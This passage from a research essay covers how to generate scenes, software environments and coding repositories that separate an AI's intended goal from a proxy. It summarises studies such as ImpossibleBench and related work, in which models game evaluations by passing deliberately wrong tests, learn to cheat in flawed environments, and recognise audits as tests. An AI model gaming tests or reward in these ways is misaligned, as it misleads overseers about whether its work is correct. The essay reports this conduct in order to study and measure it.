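However, the estimate can also be misleadingly high for an impossible level, so Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 for any level that the agent has never solved. A mouse that always goes to the corner never solves the maze, so the maze's score drops back to 0. The method would therefore work only on a mouse that sometimes reaches the cheese by accident.

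Tests of the new estimate used small grid mazes, some with a locked door and a key. In most random mazes the agent can walk round the door, so few of them teach it to use the key. With the usual estimates, agents trained by replaying high-scoring random mazes did very badly on test mazes that required the key. They did much better with the new estimate.

An even better generator learned to build the maze as the agent explored it, adding only the parts that came into view. It got separate feedback on each part, so it could more easily learn which additions caused trouble. Its lead grew as the researchers enlarged the mazes from 13 to 17 and 21 squares across, because useful mazes became harder to find at random. Training took about four times as long. Random kitchens presumably contain half-full cups beside open front doors less often than random mazes contain useful keys, so random search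 would probably do even worse in kitchens.

In 3D games or real-world robotics, it is harder to say how each environment setting affects what the agent observes. Mead and colleagues suggest that a world model guided by an estimate of regret could avoid this problem by generating the observations directly, and they name the Genie series as a possible route to highly general policies. They leave this to future work, and all their own experiments used grid mazes.

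A generator of this kind would need close supervision. Suppose the robot can't see into a mug and empties it into the sink. A model rewarded for the robot's regret could then show that the mug had been full of fresh tea. If the robot had left the mug alone, the model could have shown it full of cigarette ends. No policy could do well, and the robot would learn nothing about its goal. Developers could reduce the risk by fixing the mug's contents in the first frame and letting the model select only the starting scene.

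### The half-full cup, step by step

Developers who already have two goals in mind can describe a promising scene, test whether the goals conflict in it, and keep it only if they do. This doesn't require a generator that learns to cause regret. The table lists each step of the procedure and its closest demonstration.

| Step | In the kitchen | Closest demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| State the goals | "Throw away rubbish" and "empty the table" | He and Dragan, with 500 candidate reward functions in a hand-built simulator |
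| Draft scene prompts | Two napkins, a can, a half-full cup and an open front door | The Gemini Robotics Team, with hazards and ambiguous instructions |
| Generate the scenes | Several versions of each prompt | Genie 3 and Genie 4 |
| Check them | Is the cup there, and is it half full? | Gemini following events in Genie 4, in part |
| Run one policy per goal | Both start from the same frame | Parker-Holder and colleagues, with two instructions in one Genie 2 scene |
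| Keep scenes where the policies diverge | One robot leaves the cup and the other empties it | ReQueST, with disagreeing reward networks in small learned models |
| Obtain a label | Someone decides which robot was right | Rahtz and colleagues, with people; the SIMA Team, with a model |

The Genie 2 demonstration is more similar to the proposal than it may seem. The researchers generated a forest with two houses. The left one had a red door and the right one had a blue door. They told an earlier SIMA agent to open the blue door in one run and the red door in another, and it followed both instructions.

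If an agent had trained only in forests where the red door was on the left, "open the red door" and "open the left door" would fit its training equally well. Swapping two words in the image prompt would put the blue door on the left, creating a situation that distinguishes the two goals. Parker-Holder and colleagues weren't testing for this, and they picked the scene and the instructions by hand.

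None of these projects chose scenes from an interactive video model according to whether rival goals led to different behaviour in them. Each of the other steps has at least a partial precedent, but none of the projects combined all the steps in one system.

A good prompt for the kitchen would describe only what a camera can see, such as "a clear glass mug, half full of steaming tea, with the front door open and a woman standing on the doorstep." A viewer can check whether the generated scene matches that description. "Tea that its owner still wants" doesn't specify what the scene should look like. Generating the same table without the mug would also be useful. Both robots should clear everything there, so any difference between them must have a cause other than the mug.

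Scenes need checking because small errors add up. For illustration, suppose the model gets each of four important details right 80% of the time, independently. Only 41% of the scenes will be entirely right. If a hypothetical automatic checker accepts 90% of the correct scenes and 10% of the others, about one in seven accepted scenes will still be wrong. Developers should therefore measure the checker's accuracy on details such as how full a mug is. They also need to repeat the check after the run, in case the level of the tea changed while the robot was looking at the napkins.

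To run one policy per goal, developers need policies that pursue those goals. The easiest way to get them is to give a capable agent two instructions, one for each goal. Developers can then run a third policy, that of the robot under test, in the same scene. Its behaviour will suggest which of the two goals the robot has learned.

One run of each policy is not enough. Suppose a robot does the wrong thing with the cup in 20% of runs, through clumsiness or a glitch in the video. Two robots with the same goal would then treat the cup differently 32% of the time, so many scenes would seem to separate goals when they don't. Ten runs each would mostly solve this. If one robot leaves the cup in 80% of its runs and the other in 20%, the chance that the first will leave it no more often than the second is only about 0.3%.

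### Prompting or optimising

This procedure depends on someone thinking of the cup. ReQueST's search for disagreement depended less on that kind of foresight. In principle, developers could search Genie in a similar way for the scene in which the two robots' behaviour differs most.

The efficient way to steer a video world model is to use gradients, which show how a small change to each input would change the score. Calculating them means tracing the effect of the first frame through every later one, and two minutes of video at 24 frames per second contain 2,880 frames. Calculating gradients also requires access to the model's weights. Google offers Genie 4 through an app and, for some partners, a programming interface, so most outside researchers would have to work without gradients.

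They could instead generate many scenes and keep the best. The time this takes depends mainly on the number of goals. Each round of He and Dragan's search involves 32,000 planning problems (500 goals in each of 64 scenes), which would take 22 days as consecutive one-minute runs in a video model. With two goals, the same 64 scenes would take just over two hours, or about 21 hours with ten runs per goal. That is practical, but only if at least one of the 64 scenes separates the goals. If ordinary kitchen prompts produced such a scene once in a thousand attempts, finding one would take about 33 hours on average, even with a single run per goal.

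Naming the cup in the prompt largely avoids that drawback. Searching over prompts also seems less likely than searching over pixels to produce a smear that is half cup and half napkin, because the generator turns every prompt into a scene that resembles its training videos. But prompts bring the search back to situations that somebody can already describe.

A compromise would be to start from a few prompts, measure how differently the robots behave in each scene, and have a language model rewrite the prompts that produce the largest differences. One rewrite might replace the napkins with unopened letters, and another might put the owner's glasses among the cans. ACCEL similarly altered mazes that had already caused high regret, but here the edits would be made in words. This method could find conflicts that the developers hadn't thought of, as long as the language model wrote them into a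 prompt.

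## Scenarios and environments written by language models

Language models can write prompts for a video generator or write a whole situation themselves, as text or program code. For systems that work through a computer, such as office assistants and coding agents, a situation written this way can closely resemble ordinary use, where these systems also deal with files, messages and test results.

An office version of the half-full cup would be a colleague's half-finished report in a shared folder, presented to an assistant that has only tidied folders full of junk. An assistant whose goal is to delete junk would keep the report, but one whose goal is to empty the folder would delete it.

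### Dilemmas, played environments and programs

The simplest way to present this folder is to write the dilemma in a single message, describing the files and asking the assistant what it would do. Nothing happens after the assistant answers, so the situation can't contradict itself. But the assistant only says what it would do and never deletes anything.

In a played environment, the assistant issues commands and a language model makes up the results. The model can also play the colleague and answer questions about the report. But the folder exists only in the text of the conversation, so its details can change. If the model first gives the report's last edit as ten minutes ago and later as 2019, the report becomes junk and the right action changes.

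In an executable environment, a language model writes a program and its data before the run starts, and the program responds to the assistant. The report is a real file with a fixed date. Developers can reset the folder, repeat the run, and check afterwards whether the file still exists.

| | Written dilemma | Played environment | Executable environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers can steer | Every word of the description | The opening, and the instructions to the model that plays the user and the tools | Every file, record and rule |
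| What keeps the state consistent | Nothing changes after the first message | The playing model's memory of the conversation | Code and stored data |
| How developers check success | A judge reads the answer | A judge reads the transcript | Code inspects the final state, sometimes with a judge's help |

Executable environments, like hand-coded simulators, cover only what can be programmed. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), using a language model as the environment gives up determinism to gain generality. The paper gives search engines as an example of an environment that is impractical to code. A colleague's feelings about a lost report would also be impractical to code.

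### A thousand programmed worlds

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,000 executable environments for training agents to use software tools. The process went as follows:

1. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 made up 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop.
2. It wrote ten tasks for each scenario.
3. It designed a database that the tasks would need and filled it with sample records.
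4. It wrote the code for the tools through which an agent reads and changes those records, 35 tools per environment on average.
5. It wrote checking code that compares the database before and after a run.

When code failed to run, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times. The whole process cost about $57 per 100 environments.

Wang and colleagues also compared programs directly with a played environment by training agents on the same tasks and tools while GPT-5 made up every tool result. They tested agents of three sizes on three outside tests of tool use, and the agents trained on programs had the higher overall score in all nine cases. The gap varied a lot. On one test, the middle-sized agent scored 54 before training, 53 after training in the played environment and 66 after training on programs, while the largest agent scored 68 after training in the played environment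 and 70 after training on programs. These results are evidence about skill rather than goals, but training on situations that distinguish between goals would need the same stable feedback that programs provide.

Two language models reviewed 100 of the environments and reported bugs in 74% and 83% of them. Most bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but bugs completely blocked 12% to 14% of the tasks. The code that checked whether an agent had succeeded sometimes failed it for a fault in the environment, so the best agents came from combining this code with a language model that read the run. When GPT-5.1 judged the same runs repeatedly, any two of its verdicts agreed 95.5% of the time, though this doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

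Wang and colleagues' environments, which weren't designed to separate goals, show how easily a generator can fail to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. GPT-5 wrote the sample records so that every task was possible, and there were no tasks an agent should refuse. An agent that always used the tools would therefore behave the same as one that used them only when the request made sense. The middle-sized agent's score on questions that test resistance to hallucination fell from 76 to 71, while the other two agents' scores barely changed. Wang and colleagues suspect the drop came from a part of the reward that encouraged tool calls and penalised refusals.

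Developers could adapt this process by changing the third step. If an agent has to cancel a shop's duplicate orders, they could ask for two identical orders and a customer's note saying that the second is a gift. They could then run one script that cancels every repeated order and another that cancels only mistakes, and discard the environment if both scripts leave the database in the same state. They would also need many ordinary environments. Agents that Wang and colleagues trained on only ten environments became much worse at using tools, probably because they overfitted.

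### A repository with one wrong test

Programmers write tests that run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with expected values. A coding agent trained only on repositories with correct tests may have learned the goal "make the tests pass" or the goal "make the program correct". A generator has to write a repository with an incorrect test to distinguish between these goals.

Suppose a description specifies 10% off orders of $100 or more, and three tests check that $50 stays $50, $200 becomes $180 and $300 becomes $270. The generator changes the last expected value to $271. It can then run three programs against both the original and the changed tests.

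| Program | Original tests | Tests with one changed |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the description | Passes all 3 | Fails 1 |
| Follows the description, but returns $271 for an order of $300 | Fails 1 | Passes all 3 |
| Unfinished, and returns every price unchanged | Fails 2 | Fails 2 |

The top row shows that a correct program fails the changed tests. The middle row shows that a program can pass them, but that doing so makes it incorrect. The bottom row shows that an agent can't pass by doing nothing. If each goal gives a reward of 1 for full success and 0 otherwise, the best program for either goal earns 0 under the other. Any program that passes the changed tests must return $271 for a $300 order, so the example also meets the stricter definition given earlier.

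The wrong test should expect a value that an honest mistake is very unlikely to produce. Hardly any honest mistake would turn $300 into $271 and $200 into $180. But if the task were to recognise leap years and the wrong test expected 1900 to be one, an agent that had simply forgotten the rule about centuries would pass, and its mistake would look like a wrong goal. The agent must also be unable to edit the tests, because it could change $271 back to $270 and satisfy both goals. It must still be able to see them, because an agent that can't see the wrong value can't aim for it, so its best plan under either goal is to write a correct program.

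In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built situations like this from two existing collections of coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 either changed one expected value in a test or added a second test that contradicted the first. For tasks from real software projects, the researchers ran the new tests on the known correct solution and on the unchanged code, and removed any task where either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed value and 3.4% of those with a contradiction, so an unchecked generator would get a noticeable share wrong. They couldn't run this check on the other collection, a set of short programming puzzles, because it had no standard solutions. A generator that writes the whole repository can also write a solution to use in the check.

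Zhong and colleagues told the models to prioritize the description over the tests. GPT-5 still passed the wrong tests in 76% of the software-project tasks with a changed value, but in only 2.9% of the corresponding puzzles. Newer models may behave differently, but this contrast is a good reason to generate the same conflict in several settings before drawing conclusions about what an agent has learned.

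The original tests supply the label if they were right. A real project might have a rounding rule that the description leaves out, in which case $271 could be correct. The generated repository should therefore contain independent evidence, such as a price list on which $300 becomes $270.

Wrong tests also occur by accident. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that when a correct solution fails its tests, training penalises correct behaviour. If the agent can see such a test, ordinary training already contains a situation that distinguishes writing correct programs from passing visible tests, but it rewards the wrong one. Suppose a share q of the repositories have unnoticed wrong tests, and a share p have deliberately wrong tests for which developers reward the correct program. An agent that can do either perfectly earns an average of 1 − q by writing correct programs and 1 − p by passing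 the visible tests, so training favours correctness only if p is greater than q. If 200 of 10,000 repositories (2%) had unnoticed errors, a few dozen with deliberate errors would not be enough.

### Generating conflicts between principles

For conflicts that running code can't settle, such as whether an assistant should be tactful or blunt, researchers have mostly generated written dilemmas, in huge numbers.

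In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write, for each pair, a user request that would force a choice between the two values. They also had the models write versions in which the user clearly favors one of the values. In one request, a user who is presenting to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete drafts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

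Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then matched each real answer to a point on the range. The disagreement score is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value, across the twelve models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5. If half the models are neutral at 3 and half are at 6, the score is 1.5. If only three are at 6 and the other nine are at 3, it is 1.3 and the scenario doesn't qualify. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

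They then used OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company's models should behave, to test what disagreement between models predicts. Three language models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Spec. All five answers failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the five models disagreed strongly. When disagreement was divided into finer levels, the rate was 0.7% at the lowest level and 9.7% at the highest. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues conclude that disagreement often points to a problem in the rules. In some scenarios, for example, helping breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

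A search for disagreement tends to find situations where the developers haven't decided what they want, so no correct label exists yet. These situations are useful to know about before training, but hard to train on. The three judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. The search also misses mistakes that all the models share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so their disagreement was low, but Zhang, Sleight and colleagues interpreted the refusals as a violation of the rules at the time. The collection also contains few scenarios with a real risk involving dangerous biology or chemistry, because the generators refused many requests to write about those subjects.

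In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a scenario generator called ConflictScope. Its definition of a conflict is close to that of a distinguishing situation. Each scenario offers exactly two actions, and the two values being compared must recommend different ones. The researchers formed 2,029 pairs from 66 values in the document that Anthropic uses to guide its Claude models, and generated 20 scenarios for each pair. Only 11,188 of the roughly 40,600 drafts passed the quality filter.

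In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) moved value conflicts into executable environments. They generated 4,335 tasks across 394 environments, and psychologists checked and repaired each one. Every task comes with two model runs, one for each value, and a list of actions that distinguish them. This is a software version of the kitchen procedure, which would use two robots. The tasks don't mention the conflict, which comes up only as the agent works.

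### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's two open-source generators, Petri and Bloom, mostly use played environments. In Petri, released in October 2025, an auditor model converses with the model under test and simulates its surroundings, and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor can return the tested model to the same decision more than once by rewinding the conversation and trying a different message. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 starting scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic. Petri 3.0 separated the auditor from the tested model so that users can adjust each independently. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported its release in May and the project's transfer to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

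*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour in depth, whereas Petri looks broadly for bad behaviour. In Bloom's four stages, a model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, plays the user and tools in each scenario, and scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. Petri 3.0 includes Bloom as an option. A developer could use Bloom to generate situations in which an assistant deletes files that somebody still needs.

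Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten pairs of models. One model in each pair had secret instructions to show some quirk. Bloom told the two models apart in nine pairs. It failed on the pair whose quirk was self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores.

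When GPT-5 played the user and tools, the two tested models' scores for one quirk differed by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 points when other models played them. The same written scenario can therefore distinguish two goals or fail to, depending on which model plays these roles. Bloom also adapts each conversation to the system under test, which can make comparisons unfair, as Genie 4's planned events can, but developers can have it use a fixed single message instead.

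### From measuring priorities to teaching a goal

Researchers can measure which of two principles a model puts first without knowing which should come first, but they need to know this to train the model. The training also has to change the model's behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on. Results so far are mixed.

Liu and colleagues trained copies of four open models to favour one value at a time and tested them on the generated conflicts. The results show how training on one value spills over into others, although the training examples were not themselves conflicts. If a model acted on some other value in a share a of the scenarios before training and a′ afterwards, the spillover is (a′ − a)/(1 − a) for an increase and (a′ − a)/a for a decrease. A rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5 because it closes half the gap to 100%. Similarity between the written descriptions of two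 values hardly predicted the spillover between them, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the models' internal activity when they applied the values predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.45. Developers who correct one proxy goal should therefore test a wide range of other behaviour, including behaviour that seems unrelated.

The most relevant evidence for coding agents is discouraging. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a list of rules, including never to game an evaluation. They used generated documents about the rules and generated questions to which a rule applied. To check that the training had worked, they included two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for American companies, and the model learned to choose these almost every time. It also gamed fewer written tasks, such as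 a thank-you note scored by how often it contained words like "grateful". But in ImpossibleBench's software projects, it passed wrong tests about as often as before.

Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models in flawed coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's rate of passing wrong tests in the short puzzles rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on the rules also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward them for following the rules on the written questions didn't reduce the cheating, at least in this small model.

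In another part of the study, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through, models trained on the rules complied with 60% of such requests and the original model with 82%. Models trained on a list without the rule against causing harm resisted about as much. This control is worth copying because, without it, the general effect of training on rules would have looked like success in teaching a particular goal.

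Training directly on generated conflicts has had some success. *RobotValues* (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model on household situations where human values conflict, with prompts that named the value to put first. Accuracy rose from 32% to 78% on situations held back from training, but only from 48% to 53.5% on an outside values test unrelated to robots. These figures compare the model with itself before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether conflicts taught it more than the same number of ordinary examples would have. Because the prompt always named the value, the model learned to follow a stated priority, not to identify the intended goal when nobody states it.

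The wrong-test example would allow a cleaner experiment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes half of it, but with the opposite reward. Researchers rewarded a model for passing incorrect tests in 103 coding problems, and trained a comparison model in the same environment with the loopholes closed. In the full experiment, one group of agents could train on repositories with a wrong test and earn reward for passing the original tests. A second group could train on the same repositories with every test correct, and a third could answer written questions about honest programming. All three would then face a different conflict, such as a speed test with a broken timer that makes bad code look fast. If only the first group reported the timer, the difference would be due to the training situations.

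### Whether the wording gives the answer away

One objection to written dilemmas is that their wording gives away the right answer. If a user describes a colleague's unfinished report and asks whether to delete it, the answer is fairly obvious. A model could answer correctly and still delete the report when it is one of forty files in a real folder and nobody points out that it matters. Training on such messages might teach the model only to recognise a moral question.

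Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and the models' priorities differed greatly between the two formats. This supports the objection, but the formats differ in more than their hints. An agent also has to plan, use tools and react to results, and its priorities changed with the software that connected it to those tools. Khursheed and colleagues' models fit the same pattern, since they improved on written tasks but not on software projects.

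Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly. In puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed the tests 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but 1% of the time under a strict prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent. In the larger software projects, a similar change of prompt reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving the model a way to stop and flag the task for a person reduced it further, to 9%. A strict prompt is sensible in a finished product, but in a test of which goal an agent has learned, it would reveal the right behavior to the agent.

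Varying a scenario's wording while keeping the conflict the same can show how much hints in the wording affect an agent's choice. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) does this with 36 scenario templates, changing the model's assigned role, its instructions, the pressure on it and how favourably the text presents a value. A choice that changes with the framing is little evidence of a stable goal.

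Executable tasks don't have to mention any principle, but models can often recognise them as tests from other artificial details. Petri's Dish add-on addresses this by running the tested model inside real coding software, with its real instructions and tool definitions. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the auditor still makes up most of the tool results. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and codebases. A measure of how hard the transcripts were to tell from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated didn't change significantly. The artificial details may not have affected how often the models cheated, or enough of them may have remained to have the same effect.

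A generator can produce two nearly identical versions of a repository with a wrong test more easily than it can for a dilemma. The only difference is that the test expects $270 in one version and $271 in the other. The instructions, file names and code style are the same in both, so the agent can treat them differently only if it reads the description and works out the price.

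## When simulation errors hide or invent a difference between goals

Program code can keep two versions of a repository identical except for one expected value. A video model keeps no exact record of its scene, so the tea in a paper cup can vanish between frames. An error like this can hide a difference between goals. While the cup holds tea, "empty the table" calls for removing it and "throw away rubbish" doesn't, but once the tea vanishes, both do. Errors can also invent a difference. Suppose a robot slides the cup aside to wipe under it, and the simulated cup tips over where a real one would have stayed upright. "Clean the table" and "don't spill drinks" now seem to conflict, although in reality the same action would satisfy both.

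### Realistic pictures of the wrong event

Sharp, stable video is weak evidence that a simulation gets such facts right. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark of physical events in generated video, found that models that keep backgrounds and objects steady can still fail to produce the expected event, most clearly when something falls. In *WorldRoamBench* (2026), which tests interactive world models over long explorations, LingBot-World 2.0 had the best visual score in third-person view but came fourth out of five for memory.

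*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares interactive world models with Unity, a game engine that calculates motion from explicit rules, by giving them the same actions. In one scene, a sealed bottle of liquid tilts and sloshes. HY-WorldPlay matched Unity much better on a standard measure of visual similarity than Project Genie, Google's public app, which ran on Genie 3 at the time. But HY-WorldPlay drew the bottle at about half its proper size, and its good score came mostly from the background. In both models, the tilt of the liquid's surface was off by about 9 or 10 degrees on average. The liquid's visible area was also less stable in Project Genie's videos, though this varied a lot between runs. Such instability would be a problem in a training situation where a cup has to stay half full.

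In another scene, a rolling ball hits an object, which topples and sets off a cascade. A judge model found the whole chain of events in only 3 of Project Genie's 15 runs. It found the chain in 13 of Unity's 15, so the judge probably makes some mistakes too. Project Genie did much better when the judge answered questions about one stage at a time. The judge was then right 90% of the time on Project Genie's videos and 100% on Unity's.

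Hu and colleagues also found that models keep foreground objects more reliably than their surroundings. In a racing scene, Project Genie scored a perfect 1.00 for matching the prompt's description of the foreground and 0.76 for the environment. In the kitchen, the cup is in the foreground, but the open front door, which is just as important, is in the background.

Which simulation errors matter depends on the goals being compared. If the goals are "throw away rubbish" and "empty the table", a simulation with a cartoonish cup of tea is better than a photorealistic one in which the tea sometimes disappears, because an empty cup could pass for rubbish, and then both goals would lead the system to remove it.

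### One empty cup in five

Suppose developers ask for a half-full paper cup, but the generator produces an empty one a fifth of the time. The person labeling the scene sees the empty cup and answers accordingly. The program that interprets the answer relies on the prompt to know what the scene contains, so it treats every cup as half full.

As before, the two goals start out equally likely and people answer in line with their goal 95% of the time. Someone who wants an empty table says "remove" 95% of the time, whatever is in the cup. Someone who wants only rubbish thrown away says "remove" for 5% of the half-full cups and 95% of the empty ones, which averages

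0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23

So "remove" is really about 4 times as likely from the first person as from the second (0.95 / 0.23), but the program calculates that it is 19 times as likely (0.95 / 0.05). After one such answer, the program gives "empty the table" a probability of 95% when it should be 81%.

| Share of cups that come out empty | True strength of "remove" as evidence for "empty the table" | Information from one answer |
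|---|---|---|
| None | 19 to 1 | 0.71 bits |
| 1 in 20 | 10 to 1 | 0.63 bits |
| 1 in 5 | 4 to 1 | 0.44 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.21 bits |

Developers who know the error rate can correct the odds and collect more labels. If one cup in five were empty, they would need roughly 60% more labels. Developers who don't know the error rate will be overconfident, even if the rate is low. If one cup in 20 were empty, the amount of information would barely change, but the strength of the evidence would be roughly halved.

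The errors also don't cancel out, because they all favour the proxy goal. An empty cup makes "remove" more common among people who want only rubbish thrown away, but changes nothing for people who want an empty table.

### How big a difference survives

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far errors in a simulator can distort its estimate of a policy's return. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version. Suppose every expected reward and every transition probability in the model is within α of the true one. With discounted rewards, the model's estimate of any policy's return is then within ε of the truth, provided that α is of the order of

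(ε / (N × T × G))²

where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps that matter and G is the highest possible return over those steps. This is hopeless as a target for video, because the number of possible frames is astronomical.

Later versions use the total error in the prediction of the next state, so N drops out. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the constants for rewards between 0 and 1. Let r be the largest error in any expected reward, and let p be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states at any step. (Lobel and Parr's own measure of transition error is twice p.) The usual bound on the error in a policy's value is

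r / (1 − γ) + γp / (1 − γ)²

The second term has a square because a wrong transition at one step can affect the rewards at all later steps. Without discounting, the bound for a scene of H steps is rH + pH(H − 1)/2.

Lobel and Parr prove that this is too pessimistic for long runs, since it can count the same probability as going wrong repeatedly. At least a share 1 − p of the correct probability survives each step, so at least (1 − p)ᴴ survives H steps. If a judge scores only the final outcome, from 0 to 1, the value error is therefore at most

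ε = 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ + the judge's own average error

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler and slightly looser bound, Hp plus the judge's error.

The bound leads to a rule for comparing two actions. Suppose action A is truly better than action B under some goal. In the worst case, the simulation puts A's value too low by ε and B's too high by ε, which shrinks the gap between them by 2ε. The simulated ranking is therefore guaranteed to be right only if the true gap is greater than 2ε. Developers don't know the true gap, but the simulated gap differs from it by at most 2ε, so they can trust the simulated ranking whenever the simulated gap is greater than 2ε. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves the rule for choosing the best of several actions, and shows that a wrongly chosen action is never worse than the best one by more than 2ε.

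The paper cup is an example of the worst case. Suppose a person who wants only rubbish thrown away loses 2.94 whenever the robot removes a half-full cup or leaves an empty one, and the robot can't see into the cup. The real loss from leaving a half-full cup is 0. In a simulation that empties one cup in five, the average loss is 0.59 for leaving the cup and 2.35 for removing it. Both values are off by 0.59, in opposite directions, so the gap shrinks by twice that, from 2.94 to 1.76. Leaving the cup is still better, but the gap would be 0 if the simulation emptied half the cups, and removing them would look better if it emptied more than half.

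The next table applies the rule to scenes of different lengths, at 24 frames per second. It assumes a perfect judge who scores the outcome from 0 to 1, so no gap can be larger than 1.

| Length of scene | Gap needed if p is 1 in 1,000 per frame | Gap needed if p is 1 in 10,000 per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10 seconds | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 30 seconds | No gap is large enough | 0.14 |
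| 2 minutes | No gap is large enough | 0.50 |

These are worst cases. Many errors will change the value of both actions equally, which doesn't affect their ranking.

The rule also depends on what counts as an error. If a state is a whole frame, every misplaced reflection makes the next state wrong, so p is close to 1 and the bound is useless. A more sensible state includes only the facts that decide the outcome, such as whether the cup is there, how full it is and whether the owner is coming back. The bound then applies as long as nothing omitted affects those facts. Developers can measure p for such a state by comparing simulated runs with real ones.

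### Failures that come out as successes

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons with 335 real recordings of robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each model received the first image and the recorded movements and had to predict the remaining images. Most recordings lasted about two minutes and contained several attempts at a task. In the recordings where people controlled the movements, about 40% of the attempts failed.

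The seven models often got the outcome wrong. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows it picking the fruit up. Duan and colleagues had a judge model check the end of each generated attempt against facts about the real one, such as whether the gripper was holding the cup. On one of the two robots, five models matched an average of 51% to 73% of these facts during the first 30 seconds, and 33% to 60% over whole recordings. These models had trained on recordings from the same robot in which about 20% of the attempts were failed or clumsy, so the results are not due to a complete lack of failures in the training data.

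The models reproduced the robot's arm much better than the objects it handled. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely movements matched the recording, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the object, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Every model had such a gap. In one task, the real robot closed a drawer, but a model that followed the arm well showed the drawer still open. People usually care about the drawer and not the arm, so a model can score well on following actions and still be wrong about the facts that distinguish one goal from another.

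Errors also built up over time. The best model's overall score fell from 86 over the first ten seconds to 63 over two minutes, and the other models ended between 27 and 35. The models got the outcome right relatively often when pouring water, which is encouraging for the tea example. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because a large cup is easier to grasp than a small piece of fruit.

A simulator can also overestimate outcomes so much that good and bad actions look equally good. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict how well a sequence of actions will turn out. They altered successful sequences, for example by loosening the grip, and ran them in a conventional simulator to see which still worked. On one group of tasks, a released model gave 79% of the failing sequences a value above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful sequences scored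 only 0.002 higher on average, and using the values to choose between a successful and a failing sequence would have been no better than tossing a coin. A simulator with this flaw would hide a difference between goals that depended on whether a careless movement spills the tea.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, found a similar effect in seven other tests, each of a different world model. They looked for pairs of scenes in which a small difference, such as the position of a basket, made a robot fail much more often. In one set of simulated tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change in the success rate. The value-gap rule guards against this kind of error.

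Their work also shows how a simulation can invent a wrong goal. In one example, a real robot picks up a cloth and drops it, but in the generated video it reaches for the basket instead. Both runs fail, so a comparison of success rates would count this as agreement. A developer who watched only the video would conclude that the robot was after the wrong object, when it had actually dropped the right one. Zhang, Tang and colleagues counted how often each policy chose the wrong target or order of steps, and how often it failed by carrying out the right step badly. The world models' figures differed from the real ones by 16 to 34 percentage points on average.

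Genie 4 takes different inputs from these robot models, so the scores don't carry over to it, but Google acknowledges some related weaknesses. According to Google DeepMind's page on Genie 4, object permanence (things continuing to exist while out of view) can drift as a simulation runs longer or the user moves around. A robot that turns to the bin and back may find a different cup. According to a TechSpot report on a Google talk, Genie 4 supports a few minutes of continuous interaction, whereas scenes in Genie 3 fell apart after about a minute. That is long enough to clear a table, but the owner's return also requires simulating a person and a robot reacting to each other, which is still difficult for Genie 4. Developers could avoid this by putting a note next to the cup that says "back in five minutes", but they would have to include those words in the prompt, because Genie 4 often renders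 text legibly only when the description contains it. It also can't reproduce real places exactly, so the scene would be set in a generic kitchen rather than the owner's.

### Rare scenes and rare actions

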